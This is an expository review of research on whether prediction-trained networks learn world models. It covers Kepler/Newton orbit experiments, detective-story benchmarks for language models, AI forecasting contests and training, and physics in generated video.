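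A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of planets in simulated solar systems. The data came from 10 million systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, whose positions were encoded as 20 billion tokens. The model's predictions were very accurate, even for new solar systems. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply repeating the last position.

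The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on a small new dataset. They reasoned that a scientist with the right theory can generalise correctly from a few examples, so how a network generalises should show what it has learned. They call this test an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it changes the network and then examines its answers.

In one version, the network received 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system and had to supply the rest. Its answers were poor. In a larger version, it learned the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. They repeated this on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of the results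 were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". According to the first formula, the force doesn't depend on distance at all.

For comparison, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each unknown force from the two most similar known cases, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its estimates in all five samples. The examples were therefore enough to recover the law when the program already had the right description of each case.

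Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. It may instead follow no law. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and when the answers are erratic, the formula depends on which answers are in the sample. The formulas contain strange sines and cosines partly because the search allowed those functions. Either way, the network's answers did not follow Newton's law.

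### Whether the network could have inferred the masses

A small planet's mass barely affects its orbit. Heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, so two planets with very different masses can follow the same orbit around the same sun. The force on the heavier one is greater, but this cannot be inferred from their positions. The comparison program received the masses directly, which gave it a large advantage.

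The researchers took several steps that reduce this problem. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removed the effect of the masses. For the simulated systems, they included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same throughout an orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly pull each other around. The formula from its answers was

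F ∝ m₁ / eʳ

where e is about 2.718. This force does at least weaken with distance, but at the wrong rate, and it ignores the second mass. Missing information about the masses therefore can't explain the whole failure.

However, the network had little need to represent forces to predict this data. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. The researchers generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along its ellipse at a given time without using forces. A network that had learned only Kepler's geometry would have had a correct and compact model of the data. Its predictions would fail if a passing star disturbed the orbits, but the training data included no such disturbances.

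### The encoding and the length of context

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original network did not even have a good representation of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the representations of two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of any other two tokens, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together.

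Liu and colleagues found that the original network had only partly learned this. A linear probe on its token representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

They measured the effect of the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens D with small networks trained on simple waves:

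1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

The left-hand side is the part of the true coordinate that the probe fails to recover. The formula implies that using ten times as many intervals requires about 14 times as much data to represent space equally well. Extra data helped less in larger runs, so the formula should not be extrapolated very far.

One remedy is to represent coordinates as numbers instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well than using tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to compounding errors. When they added random noise to the positions the model received in training, it learned to correct such errors and predicted more accurately than the token version at every amount of data they tested.

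Even this network mainly represented the orbit's geometry rather than forces when its input was the last 100 positions. Probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the input to the last two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, but they are enough to apply Newton's law because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity.

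The network with the longer context predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who picked the network with the lower loss would therefore get the worse representation of force. This is direct evidence against Sutskever's view that more accurate prediction means a better understanding of the process behind the data, although it comes from a very simple case in which both descriptions are correct.

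It is less clear that the short-context network discovered Newton's law. Over a short time step Δt, the acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

Force is proportional to acceleration, which can be estimated from three consecutive positions. The network receives two of these positions and predicts the third, so a linear probe may be able to calculate the direction and strength of the force from numbers that any accurate predictor would contain. Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's mass the same in every system, and they acknowledge that their probes found only implicit knowledge. Fine-tuning this network to predict forces, as Vafa and colleagues did with theirs, would be a stronger test.

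Vafa and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Lemos and others recovered the law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. Liu and colleagues assumed much less, but their choice of a two-position context still gave the network a hint that someone who didn't know the physics might not think of. Both results show that a network can represent forces, but not that prediction alone will lead it to do so.

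### Tests on large language models

The taxi and orbit networks are small, and each was trained on one narrow kind of data. A large language model trains on text about many subjects, which may favour representations that are useful for more than one task. Vafa and colleagues also tested some large models, but newer models had surpassed all of them by 2026.

The 2024 study gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 answered every question correctly when the clues determined the whole arrangement. The compression test used different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, so the same further statements were allowed after each set. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this test, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. The models could therefore solve a complete puzzle without consistently tracking which arrangements were still possible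 in an incomplete one.

The 2025 study tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the force problem. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at ten of them, labeled only as "outcomes" with no mention of force. The models had to predict the rest. This is easy with Newton's law, because the force multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is constant within a system. Any known force gives this constant, and dividing it by the squared distance at another position gives the force there.

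Most of the models' answers were poor, although all three had trained on large amounts of text about physics. This is evidence that they failed to recognise when to apply a law, which is different from not having learned it. Similarly, Lepori and colleagues found that language models made little use of the word grids they had represented. In both cases, a different prompt might have helped. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models had also been through post-training, so their failures cannot be attributed to next-token prediction alone.

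### Why probes can succeed where these tests fail

A probe could identify the current intersection from the taxi networks' activations at least 91% of the time, yet two of the three networks failed the compression test on 90% or more of the pairs. Both results can hold because the activations also contain some information about the route so far. If a network's output also depends on that information, it can make different predictions for two routes to the same intersection, even when a probe can identify the intersection from either one.

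Knowing a map also takes more than knowing one's position on it. A driver with GPS can know where he is without knowing which streets lead to the station. The probe tested only for knowledge of position, and only on ordinary routes. The detours took the network to places where its record of the position may have been less reliable.

Fine-tuning tests which features a network most readily uses when it learns a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues suggest that these are often the features that mattered for its old task. In Othello, two different boards can have the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned networks on small datasets that assigned arbitrary labels to boards, the networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if their legal moves were the same. A network fine-tuned to report the whole board often got some discs wrong but still produced a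 board with the right legal moves.

Such a network has kept as much information about the board as its training task required, which is enough for many probes and edits to succeed but may be too little for a new task. Pretraining can still help with other tasks even when a network scores poorly on this test. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers to predict which player had more discs on the board. One pretrained to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

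*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which discusses both studies by Vafa and colleagues, points out that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions about the same network. In this report's terms, the positive results with probes and edits concern the weak sense of "world model", and the detours and forces test the strong sense. A network can therefore have a world model in the weak sense and still fail to find a route when a road is closed.

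## Detective stories used as tests of language models

Sutskever used a detective novel as an illustration, and researchers have since given language models actual detective stories and asked them to name the culprit. Scores have risen a lot since 2022, but they are hard to interpret because a correct answer can come from reasoning about the clues, from patterns in how detective stories usually end, or from memorization of the book.

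### Short puzzles from a website

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) used 191 puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where visitors read a short story and pick the guilty person from a list. The stories average about 1,200 words, and nearly all have four or five possible answers, so random guessing would be right 24% of the time. About 2,000 people had tried each puzzle, and on average 47% of them got it right on the first try. The site's ten best solvers were right 80% to 90% of the time.

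GPT-4 solved 27% of the puzzles when it had to answer at once, and 38% when the prompt told it to think step by step. When Del and Fishel added the puzzle writer's explanation of the solution to the prompt, GPT-4's score rose to 83%. Most of GPT-4's difficulty was therefore in working out the explanation, not in getting from the explanation to a name. GPT-3.5 had trouble with both, and the better of its two versions reached only 63% even with the explanation.

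Newer models do better. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on abductive reasoning, or inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence. They also tested several models on the puzzles, requiring an immediate answer. GPT-4o solved 39.7% and GPT-5.4 solved 42.9%.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 50 of the puzzles. The best model solved 73.3%, the highest recent score, which is well above the average visitor to the website but below its top ten. With so few puzzles, sampling error alone could move this figure by about 12 points either way. The test also did not include the most capable models available in autumn 2026, which would probably score higher.

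### Murders generated to order

*MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 murder mysteries of about 900 words each, written by GPT-4 to avoid using published stories. Every story has two suspects, and a program chose the murderer at random, so guessing would be right half the time. The murderer has the means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect has two of these, plus something suspicious but irrelevant, such as links to a gang.

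GPT-4 broke each of these facts down into smaller ones that imply it when combined with common sense, and the stories state only the smaller ones. For example, a suspect who owned a key to a locked study had the opportunity to kill someone there, and the story might only explain why he came to have the key. A filter rejected steps that gave too much away, such as those that used the word "motive". An average story takes about ten steps to solve.

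Three people read each of 34 stories and were right 92.1% of the time on average. GPT-4 was right 64.8% of the time when it answered immediately, 80.4% when the prompt told it to reason and to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity, and 86.0% when the prompt also included a solved example. The human readers had the same instructions that GPT-4 had when it scored 80.4%, so that score is the fairest one to compare with theirs.

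In the 2026 survey, GPT-4o scored 68.0% on these stories and GPT-5.4 scored 60.8%, again with immediate answers. Chance could explain part of the gap, but GPT-5.4 was clearly not much better than GPT-4o at naming a murderer without reasoning first, even though it led on most of the survey's other tasks.

### Longer evidence and whole novels

Two other benchmarks test whether models can find the evidence as well as name the culprit. *DetectBench* (2024) has 3,928 multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 1,000 tokens. The answers depend on an average of 4.55 clues each, which the passage mentions without marking them as important. *DetectiveQA* (2024) uses Chinese and English novels of 100,000 to 250,000 words and scores both a model's answer and its reasoning.

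The novels in DetectiveQA belong to what critics call the orthodox school, whose writers give the reader the same evidence as the detective. Many other detective writers withhold a decisive fact until the end. Even an ideal predictor could not confidently name the culprit in such a story, so a model's wrong answer would not be evidence about its ability to reason.

Gupta (2025) took the idea for *WHODUNIT* directly from Sutskever's conversation with Huang. The dataset contains nearly 80 novels and short stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. Most are by Arthur Conan Doyle, Agatha Christie and their contemporaries. The model has to write the culprit's name rather than choose from a list, so there is no fixed chance level, and Gupta gives no human score. GPT-4-turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 74.1%.

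These scores are much higher than GPT-4's 38% on True Detective, but the test may be far easier. According to *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), the models received the full text of each story, and Gupta does not describe removing the endings. If the endings were included, a model only had to find where the detective names the culprit. One of the books is *Crime and Punishment*, in which the reader sees the murderer commit the crime. The answer key can also be debatable. For Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze", it lists John Straker as the culprit, although Sherlock Holmes reveals that a horse killed Straker in self-defence.

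### Remembered endings

Even without the last chapter, these books would be a poor test of deduction. Gupta acknowledges that the models were most likely trained on the stories, and on study notes and blog posts about them, so they can probably name the culprit without deducing it. Many of the answers in the key came from CliffsNotes, a series of study guides that anyone can read online.

To test how much the models relied on memory, Gupta changed the characters' names. Replacing all of them lowered accuracy noticeably. Accuracy fell less when the new names came from the Harry Potter books or belonged to Hollywood or Bollywood stars. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which reviews several of these benchmarks, puts the fall for GPT-4o at about 1 to 3%, from 84%.

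Such a small fall does not show that the models were reasoning. Changing the names leaves the plot intact, so a model that recognises the plot can recall which character was guilty and find that character's new name in the text. The renamed copy of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in Gupta's dataset even opens with its original title and Conan Doyle's name. A larger fall would not have proved that the models relied on memory either. Some of the replacement names are very odd, such as "Dungbomb Secrets" for one culprit, and strange text is harder to follow whether or not the reader knows the ending.

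Memorization is a smaller problem for True Detective, but it may be growing. *Watson & Holmes* points out that the puzzles come from a public website, so models may have been trained on them. GPT-4 did little better than chance when it answered immediately, so it evidently had not memorized many solutions. The puzzles have since circulated as a research dataset that includes the solutions, and AbductionBench used the original stories. Some of the rise to 73.3% could therefore come from memorization.

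The MuSR stories did not exist before 2023, so no earlier model could have memorised them. They are now public, but GPT-5.4's score of 60.8% suggests that it had not learned the answers. Unlike with Agatha Christie's novels, researchers can also generate a new set whenever they suspect that the old one has leaked into training data.

GPT-4-class models did far better on famous books than on obscure puzzles, and this gap is many times larger than the effect of changing names. Memory may not explain all of it, because the two tests also differ in length, difficulty and whether the text contains the answer. These scores therefore don't show how much less accurate a model would be on an unpublished novel than on a famous one of the same kind.

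### Answering at once and thinking aloud

A network that has to name the culprit immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation before answering. Writing out its reasoning lets it do more, because each token it writes is added to its input and followed by another pass through the network.

Sutskever told Huang that thinking out loud helps, and the early benchmarks measured how much. The last column gives the scores with extra help. For True Detective, this help was the writer's explanation, and for MuSR it was a description of the method and a solved example.

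| Test | Model | Answer at once | Reasoning first | With extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Detective | GPT-3.5, better version | 26% | 29% | 63% |
| True Detective | GPT-4 | 27% | 38% | 83% |
| MuSR murders | GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| MuSR murders | GPT-4 | 64.8% | 65.6% | 86.0% |

Thinking step by step helped GPT-4 with the website puzzles but let it solve only two more of MuSR's 250 stories. Its MuSR score rose noticeably only when the prompt also explained what to look for. More computation helps only if the model uses it on the right questions, and in 2023 GPT-4 did not reliably check means, motive and opportunity unless told to.

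The more recent AbductionBench covers 27 datasets of many kinds. Written reasoning helped most where the answer depended on a chain of premises, raising a small Qwen model's score from 13.3% to 68.0% on one set of formal puzzles. It often lowered scores when models had to come up with an explanation freely. Within a dataset, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, possibly because harder cases take more writing. Salimi and colleagues also caution that a model that answers directly may still have reasoned internally, so comparing written reasoning with direct answers does not cleanly separate more computation from less.

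They also tested Jev, a commercial system that picks an answer without writing any text. It did about as well as the best language models at choosing explanations for one- or two-sentence observations, scoring 86.7% and 88.0% on two such datasets. On the True Detective puzzles it scored 36.0%, about half the best language model's score. These results are consistent with short cases needing few steps and mysteries needing many, but Jev's makers have not published its design, so something else may explain the difference.

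A model can also give an answer that doesn't follow from its written reasoning. In one puzzle, somebody stabs a man in a department store fitting room. A sales assistant last saw the victim alive at 10:36, and a customer, Justin Tanner, was in the fitting room from 10:45 until about 11:04. GPT-5.6-Luna worked through the times and described Justin as a likely suspect. It then wrote that it needed to check the security footage, which it had no way of doing, and answered "Ed Puckett", a customer who had left the fitting room before 10:25.

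A novel may supply some of the reasoning. In Sutskever's version the detective names the culprit immediately, but many fictional detectives explain the case first. A network that predicts the name after such an explanation is in much the same position as GPT-4 with the writer's explanation in its prompt. Its success would show that it could follow an argument, which is less impressive than solving the case.

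### Training a model to plan the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, proposed a way to train a model to reason before it predicts a story's next chapter. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a later paper that builds on theirs, describes the method. A reasoning model receives an outline of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, descriptions of the characters, the latest chapter in full and a short synopsis of the next one. It uses these to write a plan for the next chapter. It might reason that Rose will refuse an order because she is rebellious and sarcastic.

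A second model then measures how much the plan helps to predict the chapter that the novelist really wrote. Let s be the information about the story, p the plan and c the real next chapter. In simplified form, the reward increases with

log₂ P(c | s, p) − log₂ P(c | s)

which is the number of bits by which the plan reduces the total loss on the chapter. If the loss is 9,000 bits without the plan and 8,900 with it, the plan has saved 100 bits. This is similar to reinforcement pre-training, except that the model reasons about a whole chapter instead of a single token. It also gives reinforcement learning something to reward in fiction, where no checker can mark a plan as right or wrong.

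The method has two weaknesses for training models to solve mysteries. The model is given a synopsis of roughly what will happen, which might reveal the solution when the chapter is the last in a mystery. The reward also depends on every word of the chapter, so a plan that identified the culprit could easily score lower than one that captured the tone of the dialogue.

### What a correct name shows

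Someone reasoning from clues should sometimes change their mind as new ones arrive. AbductionBench tests whether models do this by asking them to name the hacking group responsible for a computer crime. The models receive the evidence in four to six instalments and answer after each one. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct last one.

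The first instalment may be the most informative, since it can include the group's profile and motives. The researchers had also turned off the models' built-in reasoning as far as they could. Even so, most of the correct answers came from recognising a familiar group early, and the later evidence added little. A model could identify a fictional culprit in the same way, from a familiar type of character in the first few pages.

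Knowledge of the genre is harder to rule out than memory because it also helps with new stories. Sprague and colleagues tested one cue by always accusing the suspect with the longest chapter, which was right exactly half the time, so that cue is useless on MuSR, though others may work. One AbductionBench prompt for the website puzzles told the models that "the obvious reading is usually wrong", which is advice about how people write mysteries. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored close to chance on these puzzles when they answered immediately, so if simple genre cues could solve the puzzles, those models had not learned to use them.

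A correct name is therefore weak evidence of deduction on WhoDunIt and better evidence on True Detective. It is strongest on MuSR, where the stories were new and the program picked the murderer at random, but with only two suspects, a single right answer could easily be a guess. Salimi and colleagues describe a MuSR case in which a model contradicted itself repeatedly and still named the right person. For this reason, *WORTH Benchmark* has models name the culprit and also select the sentences that support their answer. This is a better test, though a model that remembers the solution may also remember which clues mattered.

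### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would make the culprit depend on two facts placed far apart in a new story. Suppose the murderer came in through a side door. The reader learns in chapter two that the door takes a brass key, and in chapter five that the doctor carries a brass key and the cousin a steel one, so the doctor did it. If only one of these facts changes, so that either the door takes a steel key or the suspects have each other's keys, the cousin is guilty. If both change, the doctor is guilty again.

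This gives four versions of the story that differ by only a few words. A model that always names the doctor, because doctors in such stories are usually guilty, gets two of the four right. So does a model that uses only one of the two facts. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. A model that consistently gets all four right must be combining the two facts.

Two further conditions would test the other explanations. Researchers could ask a model to name the culprit of a published novel from its title alone, which would measure memory. They could also remove both facts about the keys from the new stories, changing nothing else, to measure how much knowing the genre helps the model.

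| Condition | Memory | Knowledge of the genre | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of a published novel | Usually right | A guess | A guess |
| New story without the two facts | A guess | Better than a guess | A guess |
| New story in four versions | A guess | Two of four right | All four right |

Most of the materials already exist. MuSR's program can choose the culprit and generate the supporting facts. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) includes prompts that instruct a model to write a 25-paragraph mystery with a predetermined culprit, an innocent character who looks guilty, and enough clues for a careful reader to solve the case. Someone would still have to check that each of the four versions makes sense and that no other clue gives the answer away.

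True Detective, MuSR and WhoDunIt all tested post-trained models by asking them questions. To test what Sutskever described, researchers would need to give a base model the story up to the words "that person's name is" and record the probability it assigns to each name. If the doctor and the cousin were guilty equally often, a model that ignored the keys would have an average loss of at least 1 bit on the name, while a model that had learned to combine the two facts would have a loss close to zero. If the base model failed, letting it write some reasoning before the name would show whether it had too little computation or had not learned the inference at all.

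## Predicting events and video instead of words

A language model may correctly name the murderer in a famous novel because its training data included the ending. It cannot have memorised the answer to a question about a future event, provided it answers before the event happens. Such questions also partly address Sutton's complaint that nothing shows whether a chatbot has said the right thing, because its answers can be scored against what happens.

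### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasting tests ask yes-or-no questions and use the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. If a forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, the score is 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. If such bills really pass 80% of the time, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty that they will pass would average 0.20, and answering 50% would always score 0.25. Honest probabilities do best on average, as they do under the logarithmic loss used in next-token prediction. However, a confident mistake scores at most 1, while the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

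*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows when forecasters submit their predictions. A program generates some of them, called dataset questions, from templates and published figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The others, called market questions, come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

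### Standings against human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

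The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

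Another weakness of market questions is that the systems receive the market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, examined the results of 527 forecasters in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it by more than chance could explain, given the number of tests. A system could therefore have ranked near the top by repeating the price, which requires no understanding of the event.

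In some contests, people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, so the machines aren't compared with a frozen baseline. In September 2026 an AI won one of these, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covered only about four months.

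Metaculus also runs a contest between its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's relative score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
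| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant, but when forecasters are ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The best systems now forecast short-term events about as well as very good human forecasters, but these results do not show that they are clearly better.

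### How answers leak into a test

Live contests take months, so researchers often use backtesting, in which they give a model only the information available at a past date and ask about events that have since happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the answer can leak into such tests. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher uses that question in a 2025 backtest, a model can deduce that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and only a "no" could be confirmed before then.

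Search engines cause subtler leaks. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only after the pandemic began. The search engine had ranked old pages using later knowledge. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through a model's inputs from leaks through its parameters, and cleaning the test questions cannot remove the latter. A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff date, and comparing its forecasts with people's can be circular if it copied human forecasts.

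### Training on what happened

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, but researchers can also reward a model for predicting events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open, gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date, and had the model reason and state a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score.

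The model trained on each question once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes. All 1,265 test forecasts were dated after the last training question had resolved. The researchers kept only test questions that were originally due to close before they compiled the set, which prevents deductions like the one in the Queen Elizabeth example. They also used another model to flag news that revealed later events.

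Their best result came from combining seven forecasts from a model trained on another 100,000 automatically generated questions. Calibration error, in the last column, measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
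| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The improvement closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market. Training on the 10,000 real questions alone lowered the score to 0.199, so the extra questions and the averaging contributed less.

The scaling of rewards also affected how extreme the forecasts were. A standard reinforcement learning method rescales the rewards for each question by how much they vary, which weakens the signal from rare, large errors. Without safeguards, a model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It gave a probability of zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at one press event, which was unlikely but possible. Removing the rescaling reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 8%.

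In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. One language model wrote nearly 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles, and a second checked and edited them. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, so the researchers removed or rewrote these. After filtering, 52,183 questions remained. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

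For these questions, the model had to give both an answer and q, its probability that the answer was right. The reward was

2 − (1 − q)² if right, and −q² if wrong

The reward includes a bonus of 1 for a correct answer. The bonus raises the average reward for an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right from 0.01, almost the same as not trying, to 0.11. A model trained without the bonus answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with 4% for a model trained with it.

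Chandak and colleagues started from Qwen3, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. After training, it had a better Brier score than a model with 120 billion parameters on 302 later questions from different news outlets. Some larger models still named the right answer more often. The trained model's stated confidence also became more accurate on ordinary tests of factual and scientific knowledge, so training on outcomes taught it something about judging its own uncertainty that also applied outside forecasting.

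### Hidden causes, base rates and news

A good score does not show how a forecaster reached its probabilities. Suppose 70% of bills pass. A forecaster that uses only this base rate, predicting 70% for every bill, has an average Brier score of 0.21. Now suppose a party leader privately supports two thirds of the bills, and those pass 90% of the time, while the others pass only 30% of the time. A forecaster that knows which bills she supports gets a better score, 0.13. It would get the same score whether it inferred her support from her recent appointments, which would mean tracking hidden state, or read about it in a newspaper.

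Forecasting systems draw heavily on news articles. Chandak and colleagues found that giving models relevant articles published at least a month before the answer became known raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls search arguably the most critical part of forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future by a writer who works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's main advantage is fast research and explicit base rates rather than good judgment. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents.

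Forecasting takes more than search, because the system must also work out what the documents imply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would be halved by 2040. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and people's reluctance to use nasal sprays regularly. This is a kind of causal reasoning, but experts have written about all of these obstacles, and the model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at 7%.

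It is harder to tell how much pretraining contributes. The leading systems use post-trained models, often several at once, inside programs that guide the models' research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models only about six months behind these systems, and the winner of the Metaculus Cup spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on his bot. Both suggest that most of the ability comes from the underlying models. But those models had been post-trained, so the results support at most the looser version of the third claim.

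Turtel and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of headlines, so it never learned what to look up. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a setup that trains models to search for information themselves and rewards them when live questions resolve. In such a setup, it will be even harder to tell whether a model learned something from text or from outcomes.

### Forecasting what an intervention would do

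A better test of hidden causes is to ask what would happen if somebody changed one of them. A forecaster might correctly predict that the economy will do badly if the opposition wins an election, even if the opposition does no harm, because a weak economy helps the opposition win. To predict the effect of the vote, the forecaster has to separate cause from correlation. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is unclear whether newer systems still do worse.

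A computer game, unlike the real world, can be replayed with one thing changed. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, and asked about later turns. The models could not find the answers online because the game existed only on the researchers' computers. They answered questions about the report itself almost perfectly, but their average Brier scores on yes-or-no forecasts, where lower is better, ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

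These models were no longer the best available, and many questions were about events more than 100 turns ahead. In a small pilot with numerical questions, ten people also did no better than if they had spread their probability evenly over the possible ranges. The result still shows how much harder forecasting becomes without outside news or other people's opinions.

Lee and colleagues also copied saved games, switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and ran the altered games. When the prompt described the change, the forecasts of all nine models moved closer on average to what happened. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when the prompt described the switch to a republic, but was 0.165 when the prompt included a meaningless condition. The content of the intervention clearly affected the forecasts, but 0.360 is much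 worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The researchers call these pilots demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence either way.

*Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on financial markets. Each model received descriptions of 937 news events and the recent history of 20 market indicators. It then had to draw a causal diagram showing which indicators each event would affect and how the effects would spread. A separate model forecast the market with and without the diagram. If a diagram captured real causes, it should have improved the forecast.

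None of the six models' diagrams made both the individual forecasts and the overall pattern of price changes more accurate. Those from Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, reduced the average error by 3.7% but made the overall pattern 6.9% less accurate. These diagrams contained some information, since they reduced the error more than shuffled diagrams or diagrams drawn for other events. A model might understand a cause but draw it badly, and the model making the forecasts might not use a good diagram well. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that these models could reliably identify the causes of market movements.

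### Physical laws in generated video

What happens next in a video depends on how objects move, not on an author's choice of words. If a network learns the process behind its data by predicting it, a network that predicts video should learn some physics.

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether video generators learn physical laws in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained the generators on simulated scenes of simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. Because the simulator followed known laws, they could check the generated motion exactly. The generators were almost perfect when the objects' sizes and speeds were within the training range, but failed outside it. Larger networks and more data did not fix this. The generators did get better at new combinations of familiar objects when the training set included more combinations.

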